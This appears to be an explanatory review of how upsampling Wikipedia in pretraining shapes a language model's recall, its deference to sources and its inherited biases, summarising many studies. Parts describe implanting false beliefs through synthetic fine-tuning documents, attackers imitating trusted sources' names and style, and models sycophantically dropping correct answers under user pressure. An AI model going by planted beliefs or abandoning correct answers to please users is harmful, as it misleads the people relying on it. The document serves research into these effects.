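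If Wikipedia is the only source for a false claim, no other text contradicts it. *Hoaxpedia* (Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke, 2024) collects 311 hoax articles from Wikipedia, which are hard to detect partly because their writers often followed the site's official style. Classifiers had some success identifying hoaxes from the text, but did better with each article's edit history. A language model normally trains on the text without that history, so it lacks the more useful clue.

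For a hoax about an invented person, k is zero and the formula gives the false claim 100% after a single pass. More passes matter only if the model wouldn't learn the claim from one. No published study appears to have traced a model's false answers to a particular Wikipedia hoax, so it is unclear how often this happens. The closest evidence comes from rough early tests on retracted scientific papers. Mayne and colleagues found cases where a model gave a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about its subject, but mentioned the retraction when asked about the paper itself. The model might have learned the conclusions from copies that predate the retraction, so this isn't clear evidence that it ignored the notice.

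### A stored fact against a document in the prompt

Contradictions can also arise after training, when a user gives the model a document that disagrees with what it learned. If repetition makes a learned answer more probable, it might also make the model less likely to change that answer when corrected.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five chat models on 450 PopQA questions, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how often each fact appeared in the models' training data. When the prompt contained only the question and a sentence with a wrong answer, four of the models gave that answer at least 94% of the time, whether the fact was obscure or well known. The fifth, Llama 4 Maverick, gave it for 95% of obscure facts and 72% of well-known ones.

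The models were more likely to stick with well-known facts when they had answered the question before seeing the contradicting sentence. The table shows how often each model switched to the new source's wrong answer.

| Model | Obscure facts | Well-known facts | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 71.7% | 23.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 71.0% | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 94.5% | 1.5 |
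| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 43.4% | 21.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 53.8% | 30.8 |

But popularity also affects whether a model can answer correctly at all. Without the contradicting sentence, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly. If a model is guessing at an obscure film's director, a contradicting sentence may change its answer more easily. In a version where a single prompt restated the model's answer, Llama switched to the new answer 83% of the time when its own had been wrong and 57% when it had been right. The other four models showed no significant difference. For Llama, at least, part of popularity's effect may come from whether the model learned the fact at all rather than from how often the fact appeared in training.

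The instructions in the prompt made a much bigger difference. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it every time. When told to rely on their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini still followed the document 6% to 12% of the time, Llama 51% and DeepSeek 71%.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found a less consistent effect of frequency. They gave 31 open models prompts that stated a false capital for a country and then asked for the capital. Seventeen models still gave the true capital clearly more often for countries whose names are common in text. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, which trained on 36 trillion tokens, showed no such effect. Their training data may have mentioned even rare countries often enough that further mentions made no difference, or the frequency of a country's name may be a poor estimate of how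 often the data stated its capital.

Changing only the wording of the question changed how often a model gave its stored answer by up to 95 percentage points. A fluent passage of about 120 tokens supporting the false claim raised the probability of the false answer in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points. Larger models generally relied more on memory, but further training after pretraining made some model families rely more on memory and others more on the prompt.

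Other features of a prompt can favour the stored answer. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) found that models fell back on the stored answer more often as the prompt got longer. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) found that a model may fail to correct a wrong answer if that answer also appears in the document it is given. Repetition within the prompt has the opposite effect. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) reports that repeating a claim from a less credible source can overcome a model's preference for an institutional source.

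*DYNAMICQA* (2024) compared facts that rarely change with frequently changing or disputed facts, and found that false documents persuaded models most readily about the stable ones. One might expect the opposite, since the training data should be more consistent about stable facts. Jeripity Venkata found that the number of edits to a subject's entry in Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia, had no effect once popularity was taken into account, though most of those questions were about stable facts.

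### How many texts it takes to change an answer

Experiments that implant false facts show the effects of extreme repetition. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write documents that supported a false fact, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. They then fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

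The experiments used 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The model usually began to favour the false version somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Six passes over an encyclopedia add only six exposures to a statement that appears there once. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the implanted claims had to override what the model had learned in pretraining, and the researchers didn't count how many pretraining texts supported the true version.

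The plausibility of a false fact mattered, as did the number of documents. The probability that the original model gave to the false version predicted much of the variation in success, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures. Far-fetched claims, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, needed more documents and were easier to dislodge. Implausibility can even outweigh the balance of documents that the formula relies on. A researcher on *Negation Neglect* recalled that when half of the documents supported a far-fetched claim and half denied it, the model accepted it almost 0% of the time. The formula would predict 50%, because it includes only the texts about that claim and not the rest of what the model has learned.

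Slocum and colleagues also compared training on 2,000 documents repeated 20 times with training on 40,000 different ones, keeping the length of training fixed. The repeated documents instilled the more plausible false facts about as well, but they reduced acceptance of one less plausible fact in answers to open questions from 80% to 50%. In another test, they kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. Using more prompts hardly changed the answers to direct questions, but it made the model much more likely to use the false fact in tasks that depended on it indirectly.

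To see how deep the change went, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told it that its training had included something false, and had another model argue with it for four turns. Most of the false facts survived these tests, except for some of the least plausible. In a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, longer reasoning made almost no difference. Putting a false fact in the original model's prompt also influenced how it did such tasks, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged.

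The models still didn't represent every false fact the way they represented true ones. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal states of an 8-billion-parameter model to separate implanted false facts from true statements. The classifier caught most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's training cutoff. A wrong date for an obscure bridge is more like these plausible facts than like a false law of gravity, so a model could probably come to represent it much as it does a true one.

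Fine-tuning on a single subject may exaggerate the effects of repetition. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), such training biases a model's internal activity toward the subject even when it processes unrelated text. Using fewer documents or mixing in other text reduces this bias, but also affects how strongly the model accepts the false fact it is trained on. Pretraining includes far more other text, so the same number of exposures might have a weaker effect.

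### Does upsampling make a model stubborn?

Repeating an encyclopedia in pretraining may make its answers harder to correct with a document in the prompt. The argument is that extra passes expose the model to those answers more often, more exposure makes them more probable, and more probable answers are harder to correct.

The first step follows from counting, and its effect is large only for facts that few other texts state. Experiments with Krestnikov's false rules and with the implanted facts support the second step, but they used either very small models or thousands of documents. The evidence for the third step is mostly correlational. Jeripity Venkata and Fouilhé and colleagues compared facts of different popularity in finished models, not models trained with different numbers of passes over an encyclopedia.

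A rough calculation suggests that a few extra passes would have a small effect. Claude's odds of switching to the new answer fell by about a third each time page views rose by a factor of 2.7. If exposures have the same effect as page views, going from one exposure to four would lower the chance that Claude switches on an obscure fact from about 95% to 92%. The chance would not measurably change for the mountain's height, which appears thousands of times on the web. The calculation treats a correlation as a cause, so the true effect of repetition could be smaller, but it could also be larger if the extra passes teach the model a fact it would otherwise not have learned.

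Resisting a document in the prompt is also different from resisting further training. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) updated facts in four models and checked related facts that the models had previously answered correctly. After the updates, the models got facts with popular answers wrong more often than facts with obscure answers. The paper measured an answer's popularity by how many other facts pointed to it, not by how often the model had seen it, so the result doesn't show that repetition makes facts easier to disrupt. But it is evidence against assuming that well-known facts resist every kind of change. A model could still name the right capital of France when a user's document gives the wrong one, but answer incorrectly after a developer trains it on new facts about Paris.

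## Whether repetition teaches deference to authority

A model that trains on an encyclopedia many times might become more likely to accept a new claim because it is written like an encyclopedia article or attributed to an encyclopedia. This tendency is called a source preference, and it is easy to confuse with the effect of frequency, where a model accepts a claim because it appeared often in training.

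Suppose an encyclopedia dates the bridge to 1848, three web pages date it to 1852, and the model answers 1848. If the only reason is that 1848 came up more often in training, the formula r/(r + k) explains the answer, and repeating a forum post would have had the same effect. If the reason is the encyclopedia's formal prose, a forum post written in that style would have the same advantage. If the reason is the encyclopedia's name, putting "according to Wikipedia" before any date should make the model more likely to accept it. Only style and name can affect a claim that is new to the model, so new claims are the best test of deference.

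### The argument in five premises

The argument that upsampling an encyclopedia causes deference needs all of these to be true:

1. The model can recognize text from the encyclopedia.
2. It learns which features of a text predict that other texts will agree with it.
3. Repeating the encyclopedia strengthens the link between its features and agreement.
4. The resulting preference carries over to new claims.
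5. The preference survives the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

If repetition doesn't strengthen the link, models may still defer to encyclopedias, but upsampling isn't the cause.

### Recognizing an encyclopedia

Models clearly associate Wikipedia with a certain kind of text. In one test in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, starting the prompt with en.wikipedia.org made models' output less toxic, even for a model that had trained on pages without their addresses. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, found that every model they tested could also correctly rank the test's sources by quality when asked.

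Models recognize a source less reliably when it appears under an unfamiliar name. For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), Khan, Amani and colleagues showed twelve models equivalent news stories labeled with different outlets' names. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when the label gave its name, but only 53% of the time when the label gave its X handle.

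### Formal style and agreement with other texts

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether style affects which of two conflicting claims a model learns. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two sets of details, such as two dates of birth and two employers. Five texts in one style stated a person's first set, and five in another style stated the second. After fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on all the texts, they compared the probabilities it assigned to short statements of each version. If style had no effect, each style's version would be more probable about half of the time.

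| Styles compared | How often the first style's version was more probable |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |

Frequency can't explain these results, because both versions appeared equally often. The style of the test can't explain them either, since models still preferred the newspaper version to the novel version 64.8% of the time when the test statements read like a novel. The preference was moderate on average but varied by type of fact. Models preferred newspapers to novels 80.1% of the time on dates of birth but only 55.0% of the time on employers. Among Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

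Li and colleagues suggest that models prefer newspapers because newspapers agree more often with the rest of the training data. To test this, they put the name of an invented newspaper in front of each conflicting biography. For some of the people, they added texts in a neutral style that supported one newspaper's version or the other's. For the rest, the model saw only the two conflicting biographies.

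When both newspapers had equal support, the model showed almost no preference. The more lopsided the support, the more the model favoured the better-supported newspaper, even on people for whom no other text supported either one. The same effect appeared when the sources differed only in whether a volume number was above or below 1,000. Changing the support also changed the model's preferences for styles: equal support erased its preference for newspapers over novels, and nine-to-one support for the novels reversed it.

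This is good evidence that models can learn which features predict agreement and apply them to new claims. But the evidence comes from fine-tuning on invented biographies, because a matching pretraining experiment was too expensive, and none of the styles was an encyclopedia's. A preference learned in pretraining also isn't very firmly fixed if one short fine-tuning run can erase it.

### Whether copies count as agreement

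The supporting texts in that experiment used a variety of sentence templates, whereas an extra pass over Wikipedia adds only copies. Repeating an encyclopedia doesn't change the fraction of its facts on which other sources agree. If only independent texts counted as support, upsampling an encyclopedia couldn't make it look more reliable.

But pretraining doesn't check whether two texts are independent. Learning from a passage is useful if it lowers the loss on later text, and that text includes the next pass over the same article. In the bridge example, none of the other exposures agree with the encyclopedia after a single pass. If copies count as agreement, then after ten passes, nine of the 12 other exposures (75%) agree with each exposure to the encyclopedia's date. Agreement with each web page falls from two in three to two in 12 (17%). The encyclopedia would look more reliable and the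 web pages less so, even though the training data contains no new source on the bridge.

Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored useful biographies better when a special token marked them. Those biographies were useful because they came up repeatedly, not because independent texts confirmed them, which suggests that copies can affect how a model treats a source. However, the test measured how well the models stored the marked biographies, not whether they would favour the marked source in a dispute about someone new. A model can also get better at predicting an exact copy by memorizing its wording, which need not teach it anything about encyclopedias in general.

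### Learning which sources to absorb

A model might also learn more from a source that has been useful before. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) started from the idea that a Wikipedia article usually helps predict more other text than a 4chan post does. They used invented sources in two stages of fine-tuning to test whether a model learns more from sources that were useful earlier.

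The researchers took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random aliases. In the first stage, they trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions and answers about the aliases, along with definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". This means that xyz is Cleopatra, and "qwerty" is a tag that stands for a source. Definitions with one tag were always right, so the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra. A second tag marked definitions that were always wrong, which might pair abc with Socrates when the answers about abc were true of someone else.

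In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, and saw no questions about them. The researchers then asked it about these aliases. The tags were random strings, and nothing in the second stage showed which definitions were right, so any difference in the model's answers between the tags had to come from the first stage.

The model answered more questions correctly when the definition had the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 repetitions of the experiment. The loss on the two kinds of definitions was almost identical, so a developer who watched only the loss wouldn't have noticed that the model was learning more from one source.

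The researchers then made the tags less reliable. When a tag was right only half the time, the model ignored it. When it was right 95% of the time, the model relied on it even where the answers in its training data contradicted it. The model absorbed wrong definitions that had the reliable tag more than correct definitions that had the other tag. This is the clearest case in these experiments of a model following a source despite contrary evidence.

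The effect first appeared in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size. It shrank with larger batches, but the models also did worse in general, so it is hard to say how strong the effect would be in pretraining. Unexpectedly, when asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag. Part of the difference between the two original tags may therefore come from the model learning to discount the unreliable source. The new tag's advantage disappeared when the model trained on everything in a single stage.

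Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't have a full explanation. Before the second stage, training on a new definition with the reliable tag already changed the model in a way closer to what the matching questions required. The model may have reached a state in which it learns more from that source. The researchers also tried to read a definition's tag from the model's internal state while it answered a question. This failed with the standard word order, so the model probably wasn't retrieving the claim's source.

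*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that a model groups authors with shared features into a persona and treats them as equally truthful. If this is right, a model that treats an encyclopedia as reliable could do the same for textbooks or for anyone who writes like an encyclopedist.

These experiments varied how often a source was right but not how often the model saw it. *Taken out of context* (2023) describes a design that could test repetition. Two named sources make conflicting claims about what various chatbots do, and examples of some of the chatbots' behaviour show which source is right. If both sources were right equally often and the researchers repeated only one of them, any preference between their claims about the remaining chatbots would have to come from repetition.

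### Training with web addresses attached

A page's web address is the closest thing to a tag in real training data. The method in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* puts each page's domain name at the top for the first 90% of training and omits it for the last 10%, so that the model also works without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well on average as one trained without domain names on 240 billion.

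The address then affects the model's answers. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 54.7% without an address, 60.9% after the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6% after that of 4chan. These differences could reflect learned trust, but the questions didn't contain conflicting claims, and a trivia site's address may simply make short, correct answers more likely. An invented address, factquizmaster.com, also raised the score by about 6 points. The model can't have learned how reliable a nonexistent site is, so the words in the address must have caused that increase.

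The paper offers two possible reasons why addresses help in training. The model may give more weight to useful sources, or it may organize its knowledge better without distinguishing sources by quality. If addresses helped mainly by showing which pages to trust, a quality score should help at least as much, but in the studies discussed earlier only detailed scores helped. *Beyond URLs* found that the domain alone helped less than the full address, which often names the page's subject. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from information about the subject. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, however, the domain did about as well as the full address.

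Attaching web addresses to training documents should help a model recognize Wikipedia, and so learn to defer to it. Nobody appears to have tested whether models trained with addresses side with Wikipedia when it contradicts another site.

### Institutions and repetition in the prompt

Source preferences are easier to study when the sources are in the prompt. Schuster and colleagues built 7,440 pairs of tables describing fictional people, buildings, companies and other things, with the tables in each pair differing in one detail. They attributed the tables to invented sources, asked 13 models which detail was correct, and measured how much the attributions changed the models' answers.

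Overall, the models ranked government agencies above newspapers, and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models put both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Since the agencies and newspapers didn't exist, the models can't have learned to trust them from repeated exposure and must have applied a more general preference for institutions.

Repetition could reverse this preference. The researchers set a government agency against social media users and changed how the users' version appeared.

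| Users' version in the prompt | Average shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The same user's table twice | 30.04 |
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.90 |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.17 |

A second copy from the same user made a large difference, while a second user without a second copy made only a small one. So a model treats copies in its prompt as support and gives them far more weight than another person's agreement. The same may be true in training, but this result can't show that, because processing a prompt doesn't change a model's parameters.

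The effect of repetition is at least partly separable from the preference for credible sources. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer the same way with and without the extra copy, and told it to consider credibility. When the model had to choose between a government agency and an unattributed table, the fine-tuning and instruction together cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% and kept 72.5% of the preference for the agency.

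### Real sources

Models are much worse at telling good sources from bad ones of the same kind. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that one of 132 real news outlets had given a different number. The outlet's reliability barely affected how far the models moved their answers. Its popularity had about twice as much influence, though still not much. Larger and newer models were better at accepting numbers that brought them closer to the truth, but not at favouring reliable outlets. The newest model tested was GPT-5, and current ones may do better.

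If models favour popular outlets, it could be because those outlets appear more often in training data. Khan and colleagues tested a version of this idea in ten pretraining datasets. They counted how often each outlet's name appeared together with "journalistic standards", the quality they had asked the models to judge. Fox News had a high count and a low ranking, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high rankings, so these counts don't explain the rankings. The content of those mentions could still matter. The researchers also didn't measure how much of each outlet's own text was in the data, which is what upsampling changes.

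Outlets' names still strongly affected the models' choices. When Khan and colleagues swapped the names on real articles about 3,855 news events, the models chose different articles, and telling them not to favour any source did little. The models' preferences also depended on the subject, which makes them more discriminating than general deference to prestige. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision.

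Ahdritz and Kleiman tested encyclopedias directly by generating documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Reddit, 4chan, a fan fiction site and anonymous rants, and labelling them with matching addresses. When the only document in the prompt with the answer was unreliable, the models were supposed to say that they didn't know. All of them repeated the document's claim more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always.

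The models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one, so they can use differences in quality. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did best. Scores were generally lower on pairs of real news articles, where the good and bad sources wrote in similar styles. This suggests the models relied partly on style, not just the address.

### Influence without trust

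Some apparent deference is only a reaction to seeing an answer in the prompt. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence. Adding "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't endorse B, had between half and all of the effect of adding a professor's statement that B was correct.

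Models may also give weight to a source that the prompt describes as unreliable. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), both models moved toward a predictor's answer even when told that it was right 0% of the time. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) varied a source's stated reliability from 20% to 90%. As it increased, the rate at which a Gemma model adopted the source's wrong answers rose from 1.3% to 58.6%, and a Claude model's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%, while a Qwen model's stayed between 25% and 29%.

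A test of deference to Wikipedia therefore needs at least two controls, one that mentions the same claim without a source and one that attributes it to a source known to be unreliable.

### Whether the preference survives later training

Yao and colleagues compared pretrained models with the assistants that developers had made from them, using 13 versions from five model families. They measured a model's lead, which is how far its own answer is ahead of the suggested one:

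lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

The push is how much the suggestion reduces this lead. A model adopts the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

The pretrained models already gave a specialist professor more weight than a stranger who was usually wrong. Across ten such comparisons on four sets of questions, the order was the same before and after later training in 196 of 200 cases. The strength of the preferences changed more. The professor's advantage over a bare mention grew from about one unit to between two and four in the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, but stayed about the same in the Llama 3.1 family.

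A broad ranking of sources can survive later training, but preferences between particular outlets may not. Khan and colleagues found markedly different preferences in two models that developers had made from the same pretrained Llama model. A user who insisted on an answer influenced models more than the professor did, both before and after later training. When the user suggested a wrong answer after the model had replied, the assistants changed their answers on 61% to 100% of the questions they had first got right.

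The distinction between lead and push also matters for upsampling. Suppose a model gives the encyclopedia's date, 1848, a probability of 60% and 1852 a probability of 40%. Its lead is about 0.4, and a push of 1 changes the answer. If extra passes over the encyclopedia raise 1848 to 90%, the lead becomes 2.2 and the same push no longer changes the answer, even if the model gives encyclopedias no more weight than before. A developer who counted only changed answers could easily mistake this for deference.

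### Testing repetition directly

No published experiment appears to have varied Wikipedia's weight in pretraining and then tested any of the five premises. Experiments with other designs support the premises that a model recognizes sources, learns from agreement which to prefer, applies that preference to new claims and keeps it through later training, at least in small models or for other kinds of source. The fifth premise, that repetition strengthens the preference, has only indirect support, from the special token and from copies in prompts.

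A fairly direct test would compare two models that differ only in whether they made one or six passes over Wikipedia. Researchers could fine-tune both on conflicting biographies, as Li and colleagues did, with one version written like an encyclopedia and the other like a forum post. If the six-pass model favoured the encyclopedic version more, repetition would be the likely cause. A third model could make six passes over forum posts instead. If it came to favour the forum style just as much, the effect would not depend on the source's authority.

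### Whether an encyclopedia deserves deference

Some deference is desirable, because an encyclopedia with careful editors is right more often than an anonymous post, and a model that weighted them equally would make more mistakes. In a survey of 299 American users, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that most wanted models to change their answers more for reliable sources than for less reliable ones, and would trust a model less if it didn't. Schuster and colleagues also consider trust in institutions generally good.

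But they warn that lobbyists can influence institutions, and that people institutions overlook may sometimes be more credible about their own situation. Reliability also varies with the subject, so an encyclopedia that is excellent on dates could be much weaker on a living person's motives. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) tests whether a good record carries over to other kinds of claim by having fictional informants give natural or spiritual explanations of the same event.

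Style and names are also easy to fake. People who write Wikipedia hoaxes already imitate the site's style, and Khan and colleagues warn that attackers could use names resembling a trusted outlet's. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that a model that learns which sources to trust from their agreement with other texts could learn to trust the wrong ones, because a widely repeated conspiracy theory agrees with many other texts.

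How much a model should defer to a reference text depends on how reliable its sources are and whether they are independent. Suppose an encyclopedia is right about 95% of dates and a typical web page about 80%, and a bridge dates from either 1848 or 1852. If the encyclopedia gives 1848 and three independent web pages give 1852, the probability of 1848 is only 23%. If the three pages copied one another, they count as one, and the probability of 1848 is 83%. By the formula r/(r + k), where r is the number of passes over the encyclopedia and k is the number of pages giving 1852, one pass gives 1848 a probability of 25%, which is about right for independent pages. Matching the 83% for copied pages would take about 14 passes. A developer who sets a single number of passes for the whole encyclopedia can't get both cases right.

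## Bias inherited from the repeated source

An encyclopedia can give a model a lopsided picture of the world even if every sentence in it is true. If it has four biographies of men for each biography of a woman, a model trained on it gets far more text about men. This matters even if the model doesn't treat the encyclopedia as more reliable than other texts, because text that appears more often in training has more influence on the model.

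Such a skew can take four forms. The first is coverage, meaning who and what gets an article and how long the article is. The second is framing, such as whether a scientist's biography opens with her discoveries or her marriage. The third is authorship, because people in some countries and languages write far more than others and tend to write about what they know. The fourth comes from rules about citable sources, which keep out subjects that newspapers and publishers have ignored. For example, the physicist Donna Strickland had no Wikipedia biography until she won the Nobel Prize in 2018. An editor had rejected a draft because its references didn't show that she qualified for an article, while the men who shared the prize already had articles.

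### Measured skews in Wikipedia

Gender is the easiest skew to measure. In June 2026, 20.38% of English Wikipedia's 2,135,812 biographies were about women, according to WikiProject Women in Red, a volunteer effort to write missing articles about women. The share was about 15.5% when the project began in 2015 and reached 20% in December 2024, according to Smith's *Celebrating a Milestone*. Since then it has risen by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. On Czech Wikipedia the share is 18.4%, according to Wikimedia Czech Republic's *Women Shape Wikipedia. Join Women's Month on Wikipedia 2026* (2026).

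Wikipedia's gender gap extends beyond the number of biographies. Women also appear less often than men in articles about other subjects, such as institutions and mentors, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Bridging Wikipedia's Gender Gap, One Article at a Time*. A model therefore gets fewer exposures to facts about a woman than about a man, even if their biographies are the same length.

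The size of a skew also depends on the standard of comparison. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reviews a census of 5,825 biology professors at US research universities. Women were less likely than men to have a Wikipedia biography until 2018, but 25% more likely in 2024. Since 36% of the professors were women, women would make up about 41% of those with biographies, which is more than their share of the profession but less than their share of the general population. A study of professors in Germany also found that women were more likely to have a biography, but only in science and technology.

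Bayer and Czarking0 warn that a gap in coverage doesn't have to come from bias among Wikipedia's editors. Editors clearly helped to close the gap for the biologists, though, since members of Women in Red wrote 78 of the 163 women's biographies created since 2015.

English Wikipedia's coverage is also geographically skewed. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) report in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that seven of the ten people it mentions most often are US presidents, and that the only woman of the ten is Queen Victoria. They also cite research showing that editors are less likely to come from rural areas, which get thinner coverage. Developers can add to a language skew by repeating some editions more than others. The Soofi S recipe, for example, used more passes over English Wikipedia than over the German edition.

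Political slant has no agreed measure. Some researchers count phrases that one US party's politicians use more than the other's. This defines neutrality as the midpoint between two American parties, which makes little sense for an article on Swedish taxes. Others measure how positive the words around politicians' names are, but a negative score could come from a biased article or from an accurate account of a scandal. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) cites evidence that some of Wikipedia's content leans left. Slant also varies by article, and upsampling repeats the more and less slanted ones equally. Articles edited by many people with opposing views tend to be about as neutral as comparable sources, while those by a few like-minded editors are more likely to reflect their views.

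### How extra passes move the mixture

Repeating an encyclopedia doesn't change the proportions inside it, but it does bring the whole mixture closer to them. Let w be the encyclopedia's share of all biographical text, and let s₁ and s₂ be the share of women in the encyclopedia's biographies and in the rest. The share in the whole mixture is then

s = w × s₁ + (1 − w) × s₂

Suppose that women are the subjects of 20% of the encyclopedia's biographies and 30% of the web's, and that one pass over the encyclopedia supplies 5% of all biographical text. Women's share of the mixture is then 29.5%. Four passes raise the encyclopedia's share of the biographical text to about 17% and lower women's share to 28.3%. If the encyclopedia had 30% and the web 20%, the same change would raise women's share from 20.5% to 21.7%. Repeating the encyclopedia can therefore reduce a bias if the web is more biased.

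Wikipedia and the web may differ little in how much they cover women. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, identified people named in samples from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and found that women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions. Women's share on Wikipedia is 20.4%, so training on Wikipedia four times instead of once would lower their overall share by only about 0.1 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the web figure is a share of mentions and the Wikipedia figure is a share of biographies. The method also identified only people with Wikipedia pages, which may make the web look more like Wikipedia than it is.

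The effect of an encyclopedia's bias on a model depends on the encyclopedia's share of the training text on a given subject. An encyclopedia that makes up 0.2% of a training run could supply most of the text about a minor composer, and its bias would then strongly affect what the model learns about that composer. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* makes a similar point about politics, noting that Wikipedia is probably a small part of the training data but that its share of the political content would be more relevant.

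### Inherited and amplified bias

A model inherits a bias if its answers reproduce the proportions in its training data, and amplifies the bias if its answers are more lopsided than the data. Suppose 28% of the chemists in the training data are women, and a user asks a model 100 times to name a chemist. A model that picks names in proportion to the data will name about 28 women, but one that always gives the most probable name could name the same man 100 times. The data are the same in both cases, so the amplification comes from how the model chooses its answer.

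Repetition could also amplify a bias through the learning threshold described earlier. Suppose a model needs 27 exposures to learn a fact, and only Wikipedia is repeated in its training data. Three Wikipedia articles and 12 web pages state a fact about a male scientist, while two Wikipedia articles and 12 web pages state a similar fact about a female scientist. After one pass over Wikipedia, the model has seen the facts 15 and 14 times and learns neither. After five passes it has seen them 27 and 22 times, so it learns only the fact about the man. After eight passes it has seen them 36 and 28 times and learns both. The gap in recall opens and then closes, although the proportions within Wikipedia never change. In practice the effect would be more gradual.

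There is little evidence on how recall varies by gender, because most recall studies sort facts by how often they appear rather than by who they are about. Results from Liu and colleagues and from Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models perform worse on places that get little coverage, but neither study varied how often a model was trained on Wikipedia.

### Training without Wikipedia

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, came closer to a causal test by removing one source at a time from The Pile and training 1.5-billion-parameter models on the rest. They then used an automatic classifier to score the models' continuations of prompts for toxicity, meaning profane, insulting, threatening or sexually explicit text.

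| Source removed | Share of the data | Relative change in toxic output |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | +4.2% |
| Books | 6.9% | −6.2% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 6.9% | −5.2% |
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −2.1% |

Wikipedia made the models less toxic by offsetting worse text from other sources. But most of the change came from one of three tests, where removing Wikipedia raised the toxicity score from 45.4 to 49.4. On the test closest to social bias, which used prompts about gender, race and religion, the score rose only from 4.6 to 4.8, well within the margin of error. The researchers also trained only one model per mixture. Removing Wikipedia isn't simply the reverse of adding a fourth pass, because the first pass probably teaches a model more about polite prose than the fourth does.

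Toxicity tests are also a poor measure of the skews described above. A model trained on an encyclopedia that left out most women would still score well if the text were polite.

### Political content in open training data

The main evidence on political slant is a correlation between training data and models' answers. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from six open datasets and used language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

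| Dataset | Use | Documents with a political lean | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 6.0% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, midtraining | 4.9% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 4.5% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 6.2% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3, training on example answers | 2.6% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3, training on preferences | 2.3% | 4.46 |

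RefinedWeb comes entirely from web crawls, so the lean doesn't depend on adding an encyclopedia. The true left-to-right ratios may be somewhat higher, since the labelling method identified 59% of left-leaning articles and 75% of right-leaning ones in a test on news. A ratio of one isn't necessarily the right target. Ceron and colleagues don't argue for equal numbers, and they point out that giving every opinion equal room could mean including apologists for Nazism.

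They then compared the positions in each dataset with those of the models trained on it, across eight issues such as migration, welfare and the environment. The models responded to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, each in 72 versions with 30 samples per version. The average correlation between the datasets' positions and the models' was 0.88. For Pythia it was 0.66, which was not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many unusable answers.

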